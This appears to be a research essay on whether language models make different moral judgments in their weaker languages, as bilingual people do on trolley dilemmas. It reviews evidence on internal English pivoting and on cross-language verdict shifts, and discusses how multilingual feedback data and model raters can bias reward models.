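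Later models showed the same tendency to different degrees. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, which was trained mainly on English, but only 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was built for 23 languages. It appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

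Schut and colleagues also pushed a model towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a list of numbers to its hidden states while it wrote in a language other than English. Lists derived from English sentences worked better than those derived from sentences in the language the model was writing. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like form affects what the model writes.

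Models do not always use English internally. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues examined an early version of LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese, in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024). When it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers. When it wrote Chinese, those layers leaned towards Japanese, and when it wrote French, they leaned towards English. Some models may not favor any language internally. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents some concepts in a form that doesn't depend on language.

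It is harder to tell whether Chinese is a foreign language for Qwen. *LinguaMap* (2026) found that Qwen's early and middle layers favored English when the prompts were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but this doesn't show whether they also do so when the prompts are in Chinese.

The answer also depends on the method researchers use. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states. They found a good deal of English with the logit lens, but much less English, and more of the language in use, with a method that checks whether a hidden state lies near those the model usually produces for a given language. The two kinds of method often gave different results for which language was dominant, and this was true throughout training in the two models they followed. They couldn't say which method was right,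 because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Even a clear English pivot would not show that a model has a foreign-language effect. If a model reached every moral verdict in the same English-like form, its verdicts should hardly depend on the language of the dilemma. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), which often translated tasks into English and planned in English. When the researchers removed the translation tool, the agents' behavior agreed less across languages, especially in models that had relied on the tool most. Pivoting through English may therefore make a model more consistent across languages.

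For moral verdicts, the most useful way to define a "foreign" language for a model is by how well the model performs in it, because researchers can measure this in any model and compare it directly with people's proficiency.

### Five predictions

If models have an analogue of the human effect, it should follow the same pattern as in people:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model accepts pushing the man off the footbridge more often in its weaker language | Untested |
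| Its verdicts on the switch change little | Untested |
| The gap shrinks as the model gets better at the weaker language | No suitable test |
| The gap reverses in models whose strongest language is the other one | No reversal for everyday wrongdoing; untested for sacrificial dilemmas |
| Concern about harm and concern for outcomes both fall | Untested |

The first two predictions need to be tested together, because a model that answers yes more often to every dilemma doesn't show the human pattern. MultiTP can't test them, since it has no footbridge case. Farid and colleagues provide one hint, though it comes from explanations rather than choices. Deontology was the most common type of reasoning only in Hindi. If Hindi was the model's weakest language, as its low agreement with native speakers suggests, this difference is the opposite of the human effect.

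The evidence on competence is also indirect. Jin and colleagues found no link between how many speakers a language has and misalignment, but the number of speakers doesn't measure a model's competence in the language, and misalignment doesn't measure how often the model makes the utilitarian choice.

The last prediction is the least firm because the human evidence is mixed. In some studies of bilingual people, process dissociation showed that both concerns fell, but in the Russian students only concern about harm clearly fell. A model that showed only this drop would still resemble some human samples. No published study appears to have applied process dissociation to the same model in two languages.

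### Whether the shift reverses in Chinese-built models

Li and colleagues compare their models with bilingual people. They note that most of the models were more lenient in Chinese than in English, and that people also become more lenient when they reason in a non-native language. They call the analogy imperfect because models are not bilingual speakers.

The comparison has two other problems. First, the models in Li and colleagues' study judged whether someone had acted wrongly in an everyday conflict, usually with no lives at stake. This is closer to the experiments in which people judged transgressions more mildly in a foreign language than to the footbridge dilemma, and the evidence for that leniency in people is uneven. Second, Chinese is not obviously foreign to a model built in China. If foreignness causes leniency, models that are stronger in Chinese should be more lenient in English.

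As a rough check, the table compares how often each model found the writer at fault when the story and the reasoning were both in Chinese with how often it did when both were in English. A negative number means the model found the writer at fault less often in Chinese.

| Change from English to Chinese, in percentage points | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | −24.0 | −13.6 |
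| Kimi | −15.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen | −13.0 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek | −12.1 | −4.6 |
| GLM | +5.6 | −9.0 |
| Average of these five Chinese-built models | −11.7 | −7.1 |
| Average of the other eight models | −2.2 | −1.6 |

The Chinese-built models shifted in the same direction as the other models. They were more lenient in Chinese in nine out of ten comparisons, and their average shift was larger.

The algebra of the crossed design shows what this implies. Let $L$ be the number of points that Chinese adds to the rate of finding fault in any model, and $F$ the number that a foreign language adds. Suppose Chinese is foreign to the eight other models and English is foreign to the five Chinese-built ones. For the Reddit stories,

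$$L + F = -2.2, \qquad L - F = -11.7,$$

which gives $L \approx -7.0$ and $F \approx 4.8$. For the Chinese stories, $L$ is about −4.3 and $F$ about 2.8. So Chinese makes the models more lenient, while a foreign language, if anything, makes them harsher, which is the opposite of what the analogy predicts. With only 13 models that vary this much, however, the true value of $F$ could easily be zero.

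Other assumptions about which language is foreign don't help the analogy much. If the Chinese-built models are equally strong in both languages, foreignness should not shift their verdicts, yet theirs shifted most. If Chinese is foreign to all 13 models because English dominates their training, the shift should be largest in the models that know Chinese least well. Those are presumably not the Chinese-built ones, though Li and colleagues did not measure the models' competence in each language.

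An effect of Chinese itself fits these results better than a foreign-language effect does. It could come from cultural content, from shorter reasoning in Chinese or from the instruction to think like a native Chinese speaker. Li and colleagues did not test sacrificial dilemmas, so their results don't rule out a foreign-language effect there.

### The same behavior or the same cause

If a model became more willing to push the man in its weaker language, its behavior would match the human effect, but the cause might be different. Nothing in a model's training corresponds to learning words from a parent who comforts and scolds, so researchers would need to find something else that influences its verdicts the way emotion or remembered rules influence people's.

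Associations between words are one possible cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate a medicine from 1 to 7. It always answered 5 when the description was positive and 4 when it was negative, and people showed a similar difference. The researchers suggest that this framing effect in people comes partly from associations that are stronger in a native language. That could explain why the effect weakens in a foreign language.

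A model could share this cause without having emotions. English text may connect pushing someone to their death with murder and guilt more often than the smaller collection of Swahili text does. If so, the model's framing effect should also weaken in Swahili. This would be easy to test without moral dilemmas.

Feedback training could cause a foreign-language effect in models. If developers train a model mainly in English not to endorse violence, that training may carry over poorly to other languages, and the model may be more willing to accept pushing the man in those languages. This would resemble the account in which people find moral rules harder to recall in a foreign language. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's verdicts across languages before and after feedback training. A gap between languages that appears only afterwards would suggest that the feedback training caused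 it.

How far such training carries over between languages probably depends on how similarly the model represents them. If "push" and its Swahili equivalent produce nearly the same hidden state, a rule learned in English should apply in Swahili too. Building on Schut and colleagues' method, researchers could look for a pattern in the hidden states that corresponds to forbidden harm, check whether it is weaker in Swahili, and strengthen it to see whether the verdict then matches the English one.

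Dias Costa favors the explanation that people find a foreign language harder to read and struggle to express complicated moral reasons in it. This only partly applies to models. People slow down when they read a foreign language, but a standard model runs each token through the same layers in any language. A model could still write less developed reasons in its weaker language, and a verdict based on them might give more weight to the number of lives.

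Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether differences in written reasoning drive verdicts. They compared a model's English and Chinese reasoning about the same story. Verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. So either something besides the written reasoning affects the verdicts, or the similarity score misses differences in reasoning that affect them. The rate fell to 2.9% when the short explanations given with the verdicts were also very similar. That drop is weak evidence about the cause, because an explanation of why someone acted wrongly will rarely resemble an explanation of why they didn't.

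### Weak competence as a rival explanation

As with people, poor understanding could look like a foreign-language effect, whether the model guesses or falls back on "yes". Suppose a model accepts pushing the man 10% of the time and diverting the trolley 90% of the time in its stronger language. In its weaker language, a quarter of its answers no longer depend on the dilemma:

| | Stronger language | Weaker language, a quarter of answers random | Weaker language, a quarter of answers always "yes" |
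|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 10% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Divert the trolley | 90% | 80% | 92.5% |

Random answers double the footbridge figure, but they can be detected because they also lower the switch figure. A habit of saying yes is harder to detect because it more than triples the footbridge figure while barely changing the switch figure. This is almost exactly the human pattern, even though the habit has nothing to do with morality.

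Reversing the question would reveal a tendency to say yes. A model with that tendency would look more deontological when asked whether pushing the man is wrong, whereas a real shift toward utilitarian verdicts would appear under both questions. Process dissociation is less useful here because guessing also lowers both of its estimates.

Weak language competence may well explain some current results, since Llama 3.1 70B appeared to guess in Georgian and Somali, and some models scored very low in Hindi and Arabic. Larger and newer models should have this problem less often in major languages, but might still have it in languages with very little training text.

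### An experiment that could decide

A good test would repeat the crossed design with models in place of people. It would need new pairs of dilemmas, each with one case of direct harm, like the footbridge, and one of a diverted threat, like the switch. The standard trolley cases are unsuitable because models have probably seen them discussed far more often in English than in other languages. Each dilemma would also need a version in which the harm brings no greater benefit, so that researchers could use process dissociation.

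Testing one model on about 275 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if changing the language raises acceptance of direct harm by 10 points and leaves the other dilemmas unchanged. This assumes that changing the language flips 18% of verdicts, about the rate Li and colleagues found for their Reddit stories.

English and Japanese would be suitable main languages because each has models that favor it. Dutch would add a language close to English, and Swahili one distant from both English and Japanese. Similarity matters because, as Dias Costa notes, one study of people found the foreign-language effect between Swedish and French but not between Swedish and Norwegian.

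Ideally, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training text is mostly English or mostly Japanese. A cheaper option is to compare Llama 2 with Swallow, which its developers made by training Llama 2 further on text that was 90% Japanese. Either way, they would first have to measure which language each model is better at. Researchers could also check whether the gap shrinks as a single model's command of a language improves, since the developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus have released versions saved at different points in training.

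The experiment would also need several controls:

- **Wording:** Each dilemma needs two independent translations in every other language and two versions in English.
- **Yes and no:** Half of the questions should make "yes" the utilitarian answer and half should make it the deontological one.
- **Comprehension:** Easy questions about each story would show how often the model is guessing.
- **Refusals:** Researchers should count these separately. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian on the trolley problem because it often refused to answer "Should I...?". When the question was whether the act was morally permissible, 99% of its answers were utilitarian.
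- **Reasoning:** The language and length of the reasoning should be the same where possible. In the experiments with agents, removing the translation tool seemed to help until the researchers compared runs of similar length.

Himmelreich's 99% also leaves almost no room for an increase. Varying the number of lives at stake would help, because the model would be less certain about some of the dilemmas.

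The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Direct harm | Diverted threat | English-dominant and Japanese-dominant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue of the human effect | More acceptance in the weaker language | Little change | Shift in opposite directions |
| Random answers | Closer to 50% in the weaker language | Closer to 50% in the weaker language | Shift in opposite directions, with more errors on easy questions |
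| Cultural content | Less acceptance in Japanese | Less acceptance in Japanese | Shift in the same direction |
| Translation artifacts | Depends on the translation | Depends on the translation | Mostly shift in the same direction, but differently with a new translation |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the results would be a mixture. The prediction for cultural content is based on the lower acceptance of both acts in East Asian countries.

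No published study appears to have run this experiment. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024), Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues explicitly asked whether models have a foreign-language effect, but the differences they found between languages are compatible with every explanation in the table.

The closest recent study is *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), which compared ChatGPT and Claude with Iranian participants who had answered in their native language or a foreign one. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge but chose the switch when they had both options, so they distinguish between the two acts. However, the study reports only one answer per model for each question and doesn't compare a model's answers in different languages. The human participants didn't show the usual effect in the yes-or-no footbridge dilemma,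 with 37% accepting the push in Persian and 35% in English.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. With 275 pairs, two versions of each dilemma, four languages, two wordings and two forms of the question, each model would have to give 17,600 answers. Six models would give about 106,000, close to the number of model calls in Li and colleagues' study.

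## What this means for moral feedback data collected in many languages

Developers use feedback data to shape what a model says about moral questions, so a language that affects raters' choices can also affect the model. Usually, a rater reads a prompt with two or more responses and picks the best one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. If a language makes raters slightly more willing to choose the response that accepts a sacrifice, the chatbot may learn to recommend sacrifices.

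Developers get such judgments for many languages in four main ways, and language can distort each of them:

| Who judges, and in what language | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| People, in their native language | Each language has different raters, so a difference between languages may be a difference between countries |
| People, in English as a second language | The moral foreign-language effect, and no data from people who know little English |
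| People, in English, with a machine translating the results | Translation artifacts, and labels that reflect only the English raters |
| A model, in any language | The model's own language shift, repeated in every label it produces |

### Human ratings and translated ratings

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, the largest open multilingual dataset of human preferences. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of them are in a language other than English. Earlier datasets were nearly all English, including PRISM, which was 99% English despite having 1,500 raters from many countries.

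Zhang and colleagues confirmed that raters in four of the five countries were native speakers of the language they worked in. In India, they assigned each rater to Hindi or English, whichever the rater knew better. A Tamil speaker who learned English at school and knows little Hindi would rate in English, so the assignment doesn't show whether a rater is a native English speaker. Raters in all five countries also had to read the instructions and write their comments in English so that the company managing them could check their work. The researchers acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people speak no English.

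Even native speakers can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a response that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but a model may never write a response that affirms faith. When the researchers had 21 models answer everyday prompts in English, the values in the responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. If all four responses to a footbridge question refuse to push the man, raters in every language will pick a refusal, and the data will show an agreement that may not exist. A simple remedy is to ask the model for four responses that represent diverse values, which raised the share of response sets with at least one response expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%.

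Community Alignment mostly covers everyday matters such as travel, writing and life advice. The instructions for generating its ready-made prompts excluded politics and human rights, though raters also wrote their own prompts about things that mattered to them, including religion and family. The dataset is therefore better evidence of people's ordinary values than of their verdicts on dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save five.

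Translating existing English ratings is cheaper than hiring raters in every language. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) did this to build *M-RewardBench*, a test for reward models. They used Google Translate to translate English prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, into 23 languages. They then removed items that depended on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

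To see whether the English preferences survived, they asked native speakers to choose between the translated responses:

| Agreement with the English label | Hindi | Indonesian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering and corrections | 84.1% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| After | 94.2% | 95.3% | 98.0% |

Some of the rise in the second row may come from persuading raters rather than from better translations. Gureja and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to mistakes by the raters, who had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a harmless refusal. They discussed these cases with the raters and updated the labels to fit what the items were meant to test.

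That is defensible in a test of whether reward models favor refusals, but it would be a bad way to collect moral feedback. In one Indonesian item, an anxious user asks how to prepare valerian root or kava, and one response refuses while the other offers general guidance. A native speaker who prefers the guidance hasn't obviously made a mistake, and may come from a place where herbal remedies are more ordinary. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that preferences sometimes reversed between English and another language, and that their benchmark doesn't test for cultural differences.

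Later benchmarks have used both approaches. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge responses about images, used Gemini 3 Pro to translate its items into 25 languages. *mR3* (2025) describes IndoPref, which began with 522 prompts in Indonesian. People then labeled 4,099 pairs of responses to those prompts.

Descriptions of how a dataset was made can also be wrong. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes M-RewardBench as translated by professional human translators, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and had people check the results. A researcher who trusted the 2026 description would have less reason to look for translation artifacts.

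### When a small shift changes the label

The foreign-language effect matters most for the second approach, in which people rate in English as a second language. As an illustration, suppose that 45% of native-language raters accept the sacrifice in a personal dilemma. The pooled effect that Zhu and colleagues found for such dilemmas, $g = 0.32$, converts to an odds ratio of

$$e^{\pi g/\sqrt{3}} = e^{0.58} \approx 1.8.$$

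If 45% of native-language raters accept, their odds of accepting are $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. Multiplying these odds by 1.8 gives about 1.47, so about 60% of foreign-language raters accept. If half of the raters belong to each group, 52% accept overall, and the majority label changes from "refuse" to "accept". The label changes once foreign-language raters make up about 34% of the pool.

Training on individual choices instead of majority labels doesn't avoid the problem. A standard reward model, based on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, learns scores $r$ such that

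$$r_{\text{accept}} - r_{\text{refuse}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the response that accepts the sacrifice. The difference is −0.20 with only the native-language raters and +0.09 with the even mix. A chatbot trained to maximize the score would be pushed towards refusing in the first case and towards accepting in the second.

Other starting points and kinds of dilemma give less dramatic results:

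| Illustrative case | Native-language raters accept | Foreign-language raters accept | Even mix | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, closely divided ($g = 0.32$) | 45% | 59% | 52% | Changes |
| Personal, like the footbridge ($g = 0.32$) | 20% | 31% | 25% | Stays "refuse" |
| Impersonal, closely divided ($g = 0.11$) | 45% | 50% | 47% | Stays "refuse" |
| Impersonal, yes-or-no answers only ($g = 0.05$) | 45% | 47% | 46% | Stays "refuse" |
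| Impersonal, like the switch ($g = 0.11$) | 81% | 84% | 82% | Stays "accept" |

For a personal dilemma, an even mix changes the majority label only if between 43% and 50% of native-language raters accept the sacrifice. For an impersonal one, with $g = 0.11$, the range is 47.5% to 50%. The effect therefore matters mainly for closely divided personal dilemmas, unless the developer cares about the exact percentages.

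Chance also causes a lot of error when a dilemma has few raters. If 45% of native-language raters accept, a random sample of 11 would still have a majority who accept 37% of the time. Drawing the 11 from the even mix raises this to 56%. In PRISM, each prompt's label came from a single rater.

The effect may be smaller than 0.32 for professional raters, who usually read English well. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues found less consistent effects at high proficiency, and Flexas and colleagues found none in people who had learned both languages early. But labels can become less reliable even if the percentage of raters giving each verdict stays the same. In the first study of *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, people using a foreign language reversed more of their initial decisions, so asking the same rater again might produce a different label.

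### Models as raters

Many developers now have models do some of the rating, because models are cheap and can work in any language. But models tend to rate less well outside English. Gureja and colleagues tested them on M-RewardBench. Chatbots asked to pick the better response scored an average of 3 points lower in other languages than in English, and the other kinds of reward model scored more than 8 points lower. A more accurate model wasn't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B, but its choices changed more from one language to another.

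*MENLO* (2025) collected human ratings of how native-like responses were, covering 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, and model judges did worse than the human raters. These ratings measure language quality, though, and a model that writes perfect Hindi could still judge moral questions in Hindi poorly.

A model rater may also favor a language as a whole. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports, as its title suggests, that model raters tend to give higher scores in languages with less training text. Suppose a rater adds a bonus $b_\ell$ to every response in language $\ell$, whatever its quality $q$. For two responses in the same language, the bonus cancels:

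$$(q_1 + b_\ell) - (q_2 + b_\ell) = q_1 - q_2.$$

A model rater's language bias doesn't cancel out if the responses it compares are in different languages, or if the developer keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold. Both situations are realistic. *CroCo* (2026), for example, tests a training method in which the preferred and rejected responses can be in different languages. If a biased model rater chose between such responses, a worse answer could win because of its language.

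A study of mental health stigma gives better evidence on moral judgment. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 short conversations about a person with depression and asked whether each conversation contained stigmatizing content. The conversations and instructions were in English or Chinese. Each model judged each conversation 30 times in each language, and Xu and Hu took the majority verdict.

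| Share of stigmatizing conversations the model caught | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 | 54.7% | 44.1% |

When either model flagged a conversation, it was right more than 92% of the time in both languages. The models missed more stigma in Chinese without wrongly flagging noticeably more conversations. The published counts imply about 390 stigmatizing conversations. Qwen3 caught 54 of them only in English and 13 only in Chinese, so its verdict flipped on 17% of them and its detection rate was about 10 points lower in Chinese. GPT-4o's verdict flipped on 12%, and its detection rate was about 4 points lower in Chinese.

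Both models also underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. Of 829 social media posts, GPT-4o rated the severity of 43 too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. The models gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese on most mental illness questionnaires. Xu and Hu suggest that the models need stronger evidence before they call something stigmatizing in Chinese. This resembles the leniency Li and colleagues found when models reasoned about everyday conflicts in Chinese.

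Translation could still be part of the cause, because the original conversations and their correct labels were in English and the researchers made the Chinese versions for the study. Labels from Chinese readers would help settle this.

The difference matters to developers whatever its cause. Given 1,000 stigmatizing messages in each language, Qwen3 would flag about 547 in English and 441 in Chinese. A moderation system trained on those labels would learn a laxer standard for Chinese, and someone examining the data later might take that standard for a Chinese cultural preference. Making the Chinese labels match the English ones would not fix the larger problem, which is that both models missed at least 45% of the stigma even in English.

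### Whether verdicts should be the same in every language

So far, a difference between languages has looked like an error to remove. The argument is that asking the footbridge dilemma in Korean instead of English doesn't change what pushing the man would do to him or to the five others, so it shouldn't change whether pushing him is right. Costa and colleagues begin their study with this argument, adding only that the person must have understood the problem.

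Even someone who thinks that right and wrong depend on a person's society can accept this argument, because a bilingual woman in Seoul belongs to the same society whether she types in Korean or English. If a model gives her opposite advice in the two languages, at least one answer is wrong for her.

It doesn't show which answer is right, however. A developer could make verdicts identical by copying the English ones into every other language, but that would spread the views of whoever supplied the English feedback.

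The main objection to treating all languages identically is that a model rarely has all the facts, and the language of a question is evidence about the missing ones. A person who asks in Chinese whether an employer may dismiss a pregnant worker probably wants to know about the law in China. An answer based on American law would be useless to most of the people asking. The same applies to moral questions that depend on local expectations, such as how much of a salary an adult child owes to aging parents.

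Models already make this inference. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. Each prompt was in English and Chinese. The researchers recorded which country's rules each answer relied on:

| Instruction to the model | English prompts, US rules | Chinese prompts, Chinese rules |
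|---|---|---|
| None, four US-built models | 29% | 43% |
| None, three Chinese-built models | 16% | 62% |
| Give a single answer, all seven models | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without special instructions, many answers stayed general or compared several countries. When the models had to give one answer, they mostly chose a country, usually the one the language suggested. All seven models showed this pattern, wherever their developers were based. The study can't separate the effect of the language itself from the effects of the translated wording or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. The cause matters little to a user in Toronto who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance and gets the rules for China.

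Guessing a user's country from their language will often work, since most people who write in Chinese live in China. But it fails immigrants, students abroad and others who may not know the local system well enough to notice the mistake. Wang and Suresh therefore recommend that models ask where the user is, or state at the start which country the answer assumes. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and long comparisons are hard to read.

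This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a verdict may change when the user names a different country but should stay the same when the user asks the same question about the same country in another language.

The rule also covers norms, though language is weaker evidence of norms than of law. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people within each of the five countries differed widely in the values they preferred in a response, but differences between countries on everyday prompts were small. A model that gave every Hindi speaker a traditional answer would misjudge many of them. If local expectations matter to a question about aging parents, the model can ask the user what they are, then give the same answer in Hindi or English.

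Feedback from native speakers can work against this rule. A rater in France will prefer an answer that cites French law, and a model trained on many such choices may learn to treat a question in French as a question about France, which would be wrong for users in Montreal or Dakar.

### Collecting data that can separate the causes

The easiest improvement is to record each rater's native language, the age at which they learned the language they are rating in, and how well they read it. A short reading test would be better than a self-rating. A developer could then check whether foreign-language raters accept more sacrifices than native-language raters, and whether the gap is larger among weaker readers. The developer couldn't conclude that the language caused the gap, because people who rate in a second language tend to live in different countries from those who rate in their first.

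Randomizing the language solves that problem. Each bilingual rater would judge a random half of the dilemmas in one language and the rest in the other, seeing each dilemma only once. The raters should include native speakers of each language, as in the crossed design.

Measuring the effect of language on a single dilemma takes more raters than most datasets have for any one item. Detecting a gap between 45% and 59%, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 185 people in each language. Detecting the smaller gap on an impersonal dilemma, between 45% and 50%, would take almost 1,600. Developers would therefore have to estimate the effect across many dilemmas rather than for each one.

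A shared set of items makes ratings from different languages comparable. Community Alignment partly provides one. It includes 1,146 ready-made prompts that professionals translated from English, and many of its prompts have at least ten raters. For moral feedback, each shared dilemma should also have two independent translations. Model raters should judge the same set, so that the developer can catch a shift like the one in the stigma study before it affects thousands of labels. Where native speakers disagree with the English label, the developer should keep both answers.

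Finally, the analysis should treat language and country as separate influences. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_{\text{item}} + \lambda_{\text{language}} + \kappa_{\text{country}} + \varphi F,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a rater accepts the sacrifice, $\theta$ reflects the dilemma, $\lambda$ the language and its translation, and $\kappa$ the rater's country. $F$ is 1 if the language is foreign to the rater and 0 if it is native. In the earlier illustration, $\varphi$ is 0.58.

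The data must let researchers separate the effect of language from the effect of country. In Community Alignment, all the French ratings come from France and all the Portuguese ones from Brazil, so nobody can tell the effect of French from that of living in France. The English ratings are more useful because they come from both the United States and India. India also has raters in two languages, but which language they used depended on proficiency rather than random assignment. Adding French speakers in Canada and Senegal, or Portuguese speakers in Portugal, would help more than adding the same number of raters in France or Brazil.

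With separate estimates, a developer can keep the differences between countries for users who say where they live and remove the differences that come only from language. Setting $F$ to 0 would turn the 52% in the illustration back into 45%. This treats the native-language answer as the target. The developer has to defend that choice, because no experiment has shown that people judge the footbridge dilemma better in their native language.
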